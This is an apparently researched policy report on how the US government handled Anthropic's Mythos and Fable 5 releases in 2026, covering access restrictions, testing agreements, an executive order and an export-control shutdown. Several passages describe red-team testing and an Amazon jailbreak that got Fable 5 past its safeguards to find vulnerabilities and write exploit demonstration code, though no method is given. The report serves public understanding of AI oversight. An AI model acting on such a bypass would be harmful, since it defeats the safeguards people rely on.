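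Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune he was most struck by how much everyone depended on the judgement of a few private companies that are not accountable to the public. Officials could tell banks to use the model, but Anthropic decided which banks could have it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA did not have access two weeks after the launch, although Anthropic had briefed it. The National Security Agency was already using the model, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

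At launch, Mythos Preview ranks at the "testing" level of the six-level scale, because UK AISI had tested it before release and Anthropic had given it to other outside testers, including government organisations. For the US government alone, the public evidence clearly establishes only the "notice" level, because it is unclear from reports whether CAISI's testing began before 7 April.

### The White House objects to a wider rollout

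In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not allow the military to use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. President Trump told all agencies to stop using its technology. A court blocked that ban in March, but the dispute was still going on when the agencies learned what Mythos Preview could do.

On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Both sides called the meeting productive. One official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Anthropic was using a "cyber weapon" to find friends in the government, and that the approach was working. Another said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models.

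On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to about 120. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg that night. Officials said they were worried about security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who believed that the company had less capacity than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

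Anthropic disputed the second reason. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson told Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The company said it was discussing with the government how to bring in more organisations, and it did not deny that officials had objected.

Officials told Anthropic that they disagreed with the planned expansion. No report mentions a legal order, and it isn't clear what law they could have used. Some headlines said the White House was blocking the expansion, which goes further than the evidence. Still, Anthropic had good reason not to ignore the objection, because it was in court with one part of the government while trying to win over the rest.

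Anthropic continued to brief officials in May. It briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and members of the House Homeland Security Committee the following week, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). By then the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models, and foreign regulators were asking about Mythos.

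On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. This expansion was larger than the one the White House had opposed. Many of the new organisations were in industries the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most it could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The company also wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of "close collaboration" with its partners, the software industry and the US government.

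The objection raises the launch to the level of a request. Officials asked Anthropic not to add the 70 organisations, and it publicly added none for almost five weeks, though some of that delay may have had other causes, such as the security checks. If officials reviewed the list for the June expansion, that expansion may have reached the next level, a say over recipients. There is no public evidence that they added or removed a name, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to identify the new organisations.

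Part of the objection had little to do with public safety. The government was a customer as well as an overseer, and it worried that more users would slow its own service.

### OpenAI's releases in the same months

OpenAI had models with similar skills and released them more widely. In February it had started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that loosens restrictions for people who prove their identity and work in security. It used the programme for two specialised models that spring, while GPT-5.5 itself went to its regular customers.

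| Model | Date in 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations; about 200 from 2 June |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Security professionals with the highest level of verification |
| GPT-5.5 | About 23 April | OpenAI's customers, with limits on hacking requests |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), posted on 7 May, says that GPT-5.5 was released two weeks earlier and announces a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Neowin noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on 30 April that the GPT-5.5-Cyber rollout would start "in the next few days", which is probably why some accounts date that model to the end of April.

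GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could, for example, look for weaknesses in a finished program without the source code, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the wider programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Not all of them qualified for the new model, but anyone could apply. Anthropic, by contrast, had started with a short list of organisations.

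OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public although it was also good at hacking, and relied on safeguards to limit misuse. In an example OpenAI published, the system flags or refuses an ordinary user's request for a working exploit for a known flaw, but a verified defender can get help with the same task. The underlying model was close to Mythos Preview in ability. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested, but it did less well than the newer version.

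OpenAI disclosed in May that the government had also had early access to GPT-5.5. The launch therefore counts as notice at least, and as testing if officials evaluated the model. Altman promised in a post on 30 April to work with the government on access to the cyber models, but there is no report of officials objecting to OpenAI's plans for any of the three models. Within a week of OpenAI releasing a model of similar skill to its customers, the White House objected to about 70 more organisations getting Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's safeguards and the government's interest in Anthropic's computing power may each explain some of the difference in treatment.

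### Whether the danger was the real reason

Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating how powerful Mythos was, as AFP noted in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). OpenAI had faced the same charge over GPT-2. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, lent the critics some support when he said that Mythos was not a "special model", according to Fortune (2026). UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* noted that Mythos Preview did about as well on UK AISI's easier tasks as models already on the market.

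Several models now solve most of the easier tasks, so those tasks are a poor guide to how the models differ. UK AISI independently measured Mythos Preview's advantage in long attacks, which require many steps in the right order. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI had held GPT-2 back as a broad precaution, whereas a general release of Mythos Preview would have given any paying customer attacks on nearly all the software in use. That is an overstatement, since UK AISI could not show that the model would defeat good defences, but the software flaws were real and developers were patching them.

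The critics have a stronger case that the restriction was unnecessary. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a little over two weeks later and relied on its safeguards to stop misuse. Anthropic responded in its May update that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. The two companies disagreed mainly about how well safeguards work, and OpenAI's decision to release does not prove that its own were good enough.

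A shortage of computing power is a more plausible second motive. The draft that leaked in March described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release, and the White House thought Anthropic was short of capacity. The company's denial and the $100 million in free credits, enough to buy 800 billion tokens of output at its own prices, are evidence against this motive. But a launch to every customer might have created far more demand than those credits. The draft gave the danger of cyberattacks as the reason for starting with defenders, and Anthropic could have believed that while also being unable to serve everyone.

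## May and June 2026: testing agreements and the executive order on early access

While officials and Anthropic were still discussing who else could use Mythos Preview, the government was also making arrangements for other companies' models. On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, announced that three more developers would give it models before release. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to show their most capable models to the government before giving them to outside partners.

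### The agreements of 5 May

The three developers were Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had had similar agreements since August 2024, and CAISI had now renegotiated them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains the changes only in general terms, saying they reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the two older partnerships now had updated memorandums of understanding.

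CAISI can test the companies' models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. An ordinary version might refuse to write a working exploit even if it were able to, so testers could miss an ability that an attacker with a good jailbreak would soon find. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where staff can use secret information that British testers in 2023 had to keep out of their questions. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

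By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that had not been released. The announcement did not name the models, and the total does not show how often a company changed anything as a result.

Microsoft announced a parallel agreement with UK AISI on the same day. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company and NIST will develop shared methods and datasets for provoking unexpected behaviour and misuse. The UK AISI agreement also covers how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations.

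All these agreements fall at the testing level of the six-level scale. Nothing in NIST's announcement gives CAISI a say over when a company launches a model or who receives it.

### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

The Commerce Department had taken its announcement offline by 11 May, and neither the department nor the White House answered Reuters' questions about the removal (Rozen, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, relayed a Washington Post report that the cause was "sensitivity" at the White House. The Post's sources described a "knife fight" between Commerce and national security aides over who should test AI models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had proposed a new testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

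The intelligence agencies know a great deal about hacking. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, pointed out that they also hold classified information that CAISI's experts may not be able to see. But a model might also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and codebreaking, has no particular expertise in those weapons. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should help with testing but not take it over.

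Officials also disagreed in public about how strict the review should be. On 6 May Kevin Hassett compared the plan to drug approval and suggested releasing models only once they had been "proven safe". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X the same day that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026).

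### The signing that Trump called off

On 19 May, Cairncross's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on a draft order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The draft would have let companies give the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Some companies wanted a much shorter period, such as 14 days, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO.

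The White House invited the heads of several AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had spoken with Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

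Sacks, who had left as the White House's AI czar in March but still advised the president, had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. He then told Trump that a voluntary review could in practice become a licensing requirement and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. According to Görgen, Sacks had also argued on television that the bigger danger came from abroad. He said Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking skills within six months, and that the right response was to strengthen American computer systems rather than constrain American companies.

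That last argument was a weak reason to reject this particular draft, because most of the text was about strengthening the government's own systems. The worry about delay was more substantial. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, agreed that companies that took part would release models later than those that did not. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day window, CAISI might have had all six to review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the delay was worth accepting, because without an order officials would keep getting access to models through private channels, on terms that changed from case to case. The dispute over Mythos Preview in April was a good example of this.

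The industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the voluntary review. Only 16 days before the cancelled ceremony, Musk's xAI had agreed to let CAISI test its models, so it evidently found pre-release testing alone acceptable. Trump's supporters were divided too. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him that week to have the government test and approve powerful models before release.

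### The text signed on 2 June

Wiles, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revived the order within two weeks, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off a decision forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. After a meeting on Monday 1 June, which Sacks joined remotely, Trump approved a version with a 30-day window. Aides finished the wording the next morning, and Trump signed it in private.

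The draft order that Trump refused to sign, which Gizmodo published in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was almost identical to the final order. The only important difference in the section on frontier models is that the final order shortened the window from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the cancelled version as having stricter requirements. An Axios source credited Sacks with winning the shorter window, and also said that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing, although that clause was already in the cancelled draft.

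Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the order. In a policy paper published the same day, OpenAI also asked for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* noted that such a rule would also benefit OpenAI commercially, because large companies can afford reviews more easily than small ones, and cheap Chinese models might lose access to the American market.

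### What section 3 provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives instructions only to government agencies, not to companies. Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a secret test and a voluntary framework. They completed the framework in early August.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process", a set of tasks that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that scores above a threshold is a "covered frontier model". President Biden's reporting duty was based on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer could work out for itself. Under the new order, a developer cannot know the threshold unless officials disclose it, and the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerously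 good at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording could mean that the director only sets the threshold, or that the director also rules on each model. Either way, setting a secret threshold gives the director a good deal of control over the result.

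This largely settled the argument between the agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, while NIST, to which CAISI belongs, is only consulted. CAISI's agreements with the companies remained in place. Later in June, however, Senator Ted Budd's office published *CAISI Letter* (2026), in which he asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings.

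For developers, the framework has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders.
3. The developer and the government can choose together which trusted partners get the model early.

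As with Project Glasswing, early access is meant to give defenders a head start. Another section of the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Anthropic was in conflict with the administration, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection of partners against such companies.

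Finally, section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls, so the order does not promise that the government will never stop a release. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue officials for breaking the order if they kept a model for 40 days or treated the review as compulsory.

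### When the 30 days run

Many reports wrongly described the 30 days as a period before public release. They include Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR story, and a Fortune article (2026) that described vetting for up to a month before models went public. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the law firm Fenwick's advice to businesses by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, makes the same mistake.

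The order gives the government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is the first trusted partner. Selected companies and institutions come next, then the public. The order sets no length for the partners' period and no date for general availability. It doesn't explain how the 30 days would apply to a developer that planned to launch to everyone at once.

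### One launch on a calendar

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical company from earlier, has a new model almost ready at the start of 2027 and decides to follow every step.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Can Larch decline? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Larch asks whether its model is a covered frontier model. | Yes |
| 18 January | Officials reply that it is. | Larch has no vote on the answer, but the answer alone does not oblige it to do anything. |
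| 20 January | The government gets access to the model. | Yes, and Larch can offer fewer than 30 days. |
| 12 February | Larch and officials agree on a list of forty partners. | Yes, Larch can choose its own partners. |
| 19 February | The 30 days end and the partners get the model. | Yes, Larch can do without a partner stage. |
| 19 March | The model becomes generally available. | Larch chooses the date. |

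The order sets only the 30 days between 20 January and 19 February. It does not set how long officials take to answer Larch's first question or how long the partners have the model before the public does. In this example, 74 days pass between the question and the public launch. A customer who read that the review lasted 30 days "before public release" would have expected the model on 19 February, four weeks too early. Under the 90-day window in the May draft, the partners would have received the model on 20 April and, if they still had it to themselves for four weeks, the public would have received it on 18 May.

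By following every step, Larch gives officials a say in who receives the model, the fifth of the six levels, although nobody has ordered it to do anything. It could instead refuse at the start and launch as soon as the model was finished, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warned that refusing might still put developers at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, wrote that a company that skipped the review could expect criticism if its model later harmed national security.

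## June 2026: the export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic released a public model, Claude Fable 5, and a restricted version of it, Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

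| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners. |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got around the safeguards. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its letter, and Anthropic shuts down both models. |
| 26 June | The department lets a listed set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
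| 30 June | The department withdraws its controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. |

### The launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to everyone else. When a customer asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

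Anthropic set the classifiers that filter requests to block some that were probably harmless, so that a user who tricked the classifiers slightly would reach only harmless material. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that it would frustrate customers. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that no company had strong enough safeguards for models like Mythos Preview. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

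According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping the company attack the safeguards before release. None found a universal jailbreak. In the system card, Anthropic described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

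Officials therefore knew the model was coming. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government had not objected. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company went further, telling Reuters that the government had approved the launch. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and no law required the company to get approval.

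### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June and shared a report in which Amazon researchers had got around the new safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Officials then talked to Anthropic for hours on Friday and failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details.

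The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. On the six-level scale, the calls on Friday were requests and the letter was an order.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, but did not explain what they might do with them.

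### How an export rule became a shutdown

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian products and technology that could also serve military purposes. BIS normally makes a new rule by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. It can act much faster by sending one company an is-informed letter, a private notice that immediately requires the company to have a licence for a particular kind of export.

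Export law also covers some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a German engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as a deemed export to Germany. The rule doesn't cover transfers to US citizens or permanent residents. American encryption firms faced a similar rule for their foreign staff until the reform of 2000. Lutnick's letter covered both ordinary and deemed exports, so it applied to users abroad, foreign users inside the United States, and Anthropic's foreign employees.

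To obey the order and keep the models running, Anthropic would have had to determine every user's legal status immediately. A billing address does not show whether someone is a citizen. Blocking foreign internet connections would have cut off an American in Paris but not a French student in Boston. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* raised the further difficulty that many customers had built the models into their own software and automated agents. Anthropic often could not see who was using those. With no reliable way to check nationality, it suspended access for everyone, including customers in allied countries. Its other models stayed online.

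Commerce has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concern specific customers that may be involved in weapons programmes. The Anthropic letter was much broader and is the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

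Both legal grounds for the letter were unusual too. Lutnick relied on a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. He also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users, which applies to specific countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use that regulation to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

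In a letter on 18 June, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires before the government controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for an is-informed letter (S&P Global, 2026).

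### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

The order also depended on treating a foreigner who queries a model as the recipient of an export. Before June, Commerce had distinguished between using software remotely and transferring it. The table applies that earlier practice to four cases, assuming the model is a controlled technology.

| Case | What the foreign person receives | An export under the earlier practice? |
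|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends the weights to a company in Lyon | The model itself | Yes |
| A German engineer on a temporary visa works with the weights in California | The model itself | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A customer in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question | An answer | Probably not |
| A French student in Boston asks the same question | An answer | Probably not |

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that, according to a 2016 BIS statement, potential access to a technology is not a release. Fable 5's users never see its weights, architecture or source code. Cloud companies that let foreigners use their software remotely also relied on three advisory opinions, which BIS issued between 2009 and 2014 and still has on its website. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to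 bring such use under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

Commerce could argue that a model's answers can reveal the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But as the Harvard essay explains, the rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If reconstructing a program is too laborious to count as a release, distillation probably is as well.

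In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) offered an argument more helpful to the government. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 explained how to build such an item, the explanation might be controlled technology, and the user would certainly have received it. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. To justify cutting off people who use Fable 5 for spreadsheets, the government would have to show that the safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

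The order's legal basis was therefore strongest where Anthropic's foreign employees handled the weights and weakest where it affected ordinary customers. No court has ruled on the order. Legion, a litigation-technology start-up with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane.

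### What Amazon's researchers had found

Sources disagree about which model the researchers had jailbroken. Axios reported that Amazon had shown officials how to get into parts of the "powerful new Mythos model". Anthropic said the bypass was of Fable 5's safeguards, and so did David Sacks, by then a former White House official, when he set out the government's case. The disagreement may be only about names, because anyone who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would be using the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

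The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) gave another reason for the order, namely that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Neither Anthropic's timeline nor Axios' account mentions such a group.

By Anthropic's account, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said the administration had turned to export controls only because Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

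Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the jailbreak was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. When it later tried to reproduce the results, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached any ability that only a Mythos-level model has.

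Some outside experts agreed. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

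If weaker public models could do everything in the report, the report gave attackers nothing new. Someone might still have been able to take the same technique further, and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing it down, but the government has not published any evidence that someone could. When members of Congress asked Kessler in July whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate.

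Officials also objected to Anthropic's reaction. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" in handling the release. The source said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, so by this account the company's refusal on Friday mattered at least as much as the flaw.

### The terms of the return

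Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic had chosen who got its strongest model during Project Glasswing, though officials sometimes objected, but for a few days at the end of June nobody could receive Mythos 5 without the Commerce Department's permission.

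Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out the three commitments by Anthropic that he listed in his letter: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick also warned that the department could impose a licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

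The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 then passes those requests to Opus 4.8. Some users complained within days that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

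Anthropic made more detailed promises of its own:

- Government testers would get expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, before a broad release.
- Anthropic would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes.
- It would provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research.

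The company had already given the government early access under voluntary agreements, but it made these promises after officials had shown they could shut down its best product. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it added more to what users can do with existing tools, worked for more kinds of attack, took less effort to turn into an attack, or was easier for others to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. If the scale had existed on 12 June, both sides would have had more specific criteria to argue about, although they might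 still have disagreed about the score.

### Anthropic's call for a legal process

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to stop a release under certain conditions. In an essay published days before the order, Amodei wrote that the government should have the power to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated its support for this power, provided that a law set out an open and fair process "grounded in technical facts". When Fable 5 returned, the company called for strong regulation that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

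The order met few of these conditions. Lutnick sent it privately and published no standard that Anthropic had failed to meet. The company says it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak by the time it shut the models down. Spencer Fane noted that the withdrawal letter contained no criteria for imposing controls again and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm represents Legion and was hardly neutral, but the four House members had asked Lutnick many of the same questions on 18 June.

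The best argument for acting without such a process is that waiting weeks for a hearing would have been dangerous if the jailbreak had really made Fable 5 a weapon. But a law could allow an emergency suspension and require officials to justify it soon afterwards.

### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Many observers suspected that the order was punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. That dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked the company to make its models available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

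Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models as essential to national security. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) later noted that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the designation followed.

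Hegseth used two laws, and courts reached opposite results on them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk under the military procurement law that Hegseth had invoked. By then the government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic could secretly interfere with models it had delivered.

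On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a model refusing to work during a military operation. The law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges said they did not dispute the California ruling. They accepted that the military procurement law required a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have, but found no such requirement in the law before them, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

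Neither court considered the June order. Lin's ruling makes it more plausible that the order was retaliation, because she found that Trump and Hegseth had already punished Anthropic for its views. Hegseth also celebrated the export controls and said they proved the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. But the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued the order, the day after a specific warning from one of Anthropic's investors.

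The government did not restrict other companies' models at the time. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. The distinction was plausible for Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It was less convincing for Fable 5, because weaker models could reproduce the results that led to its restriction.

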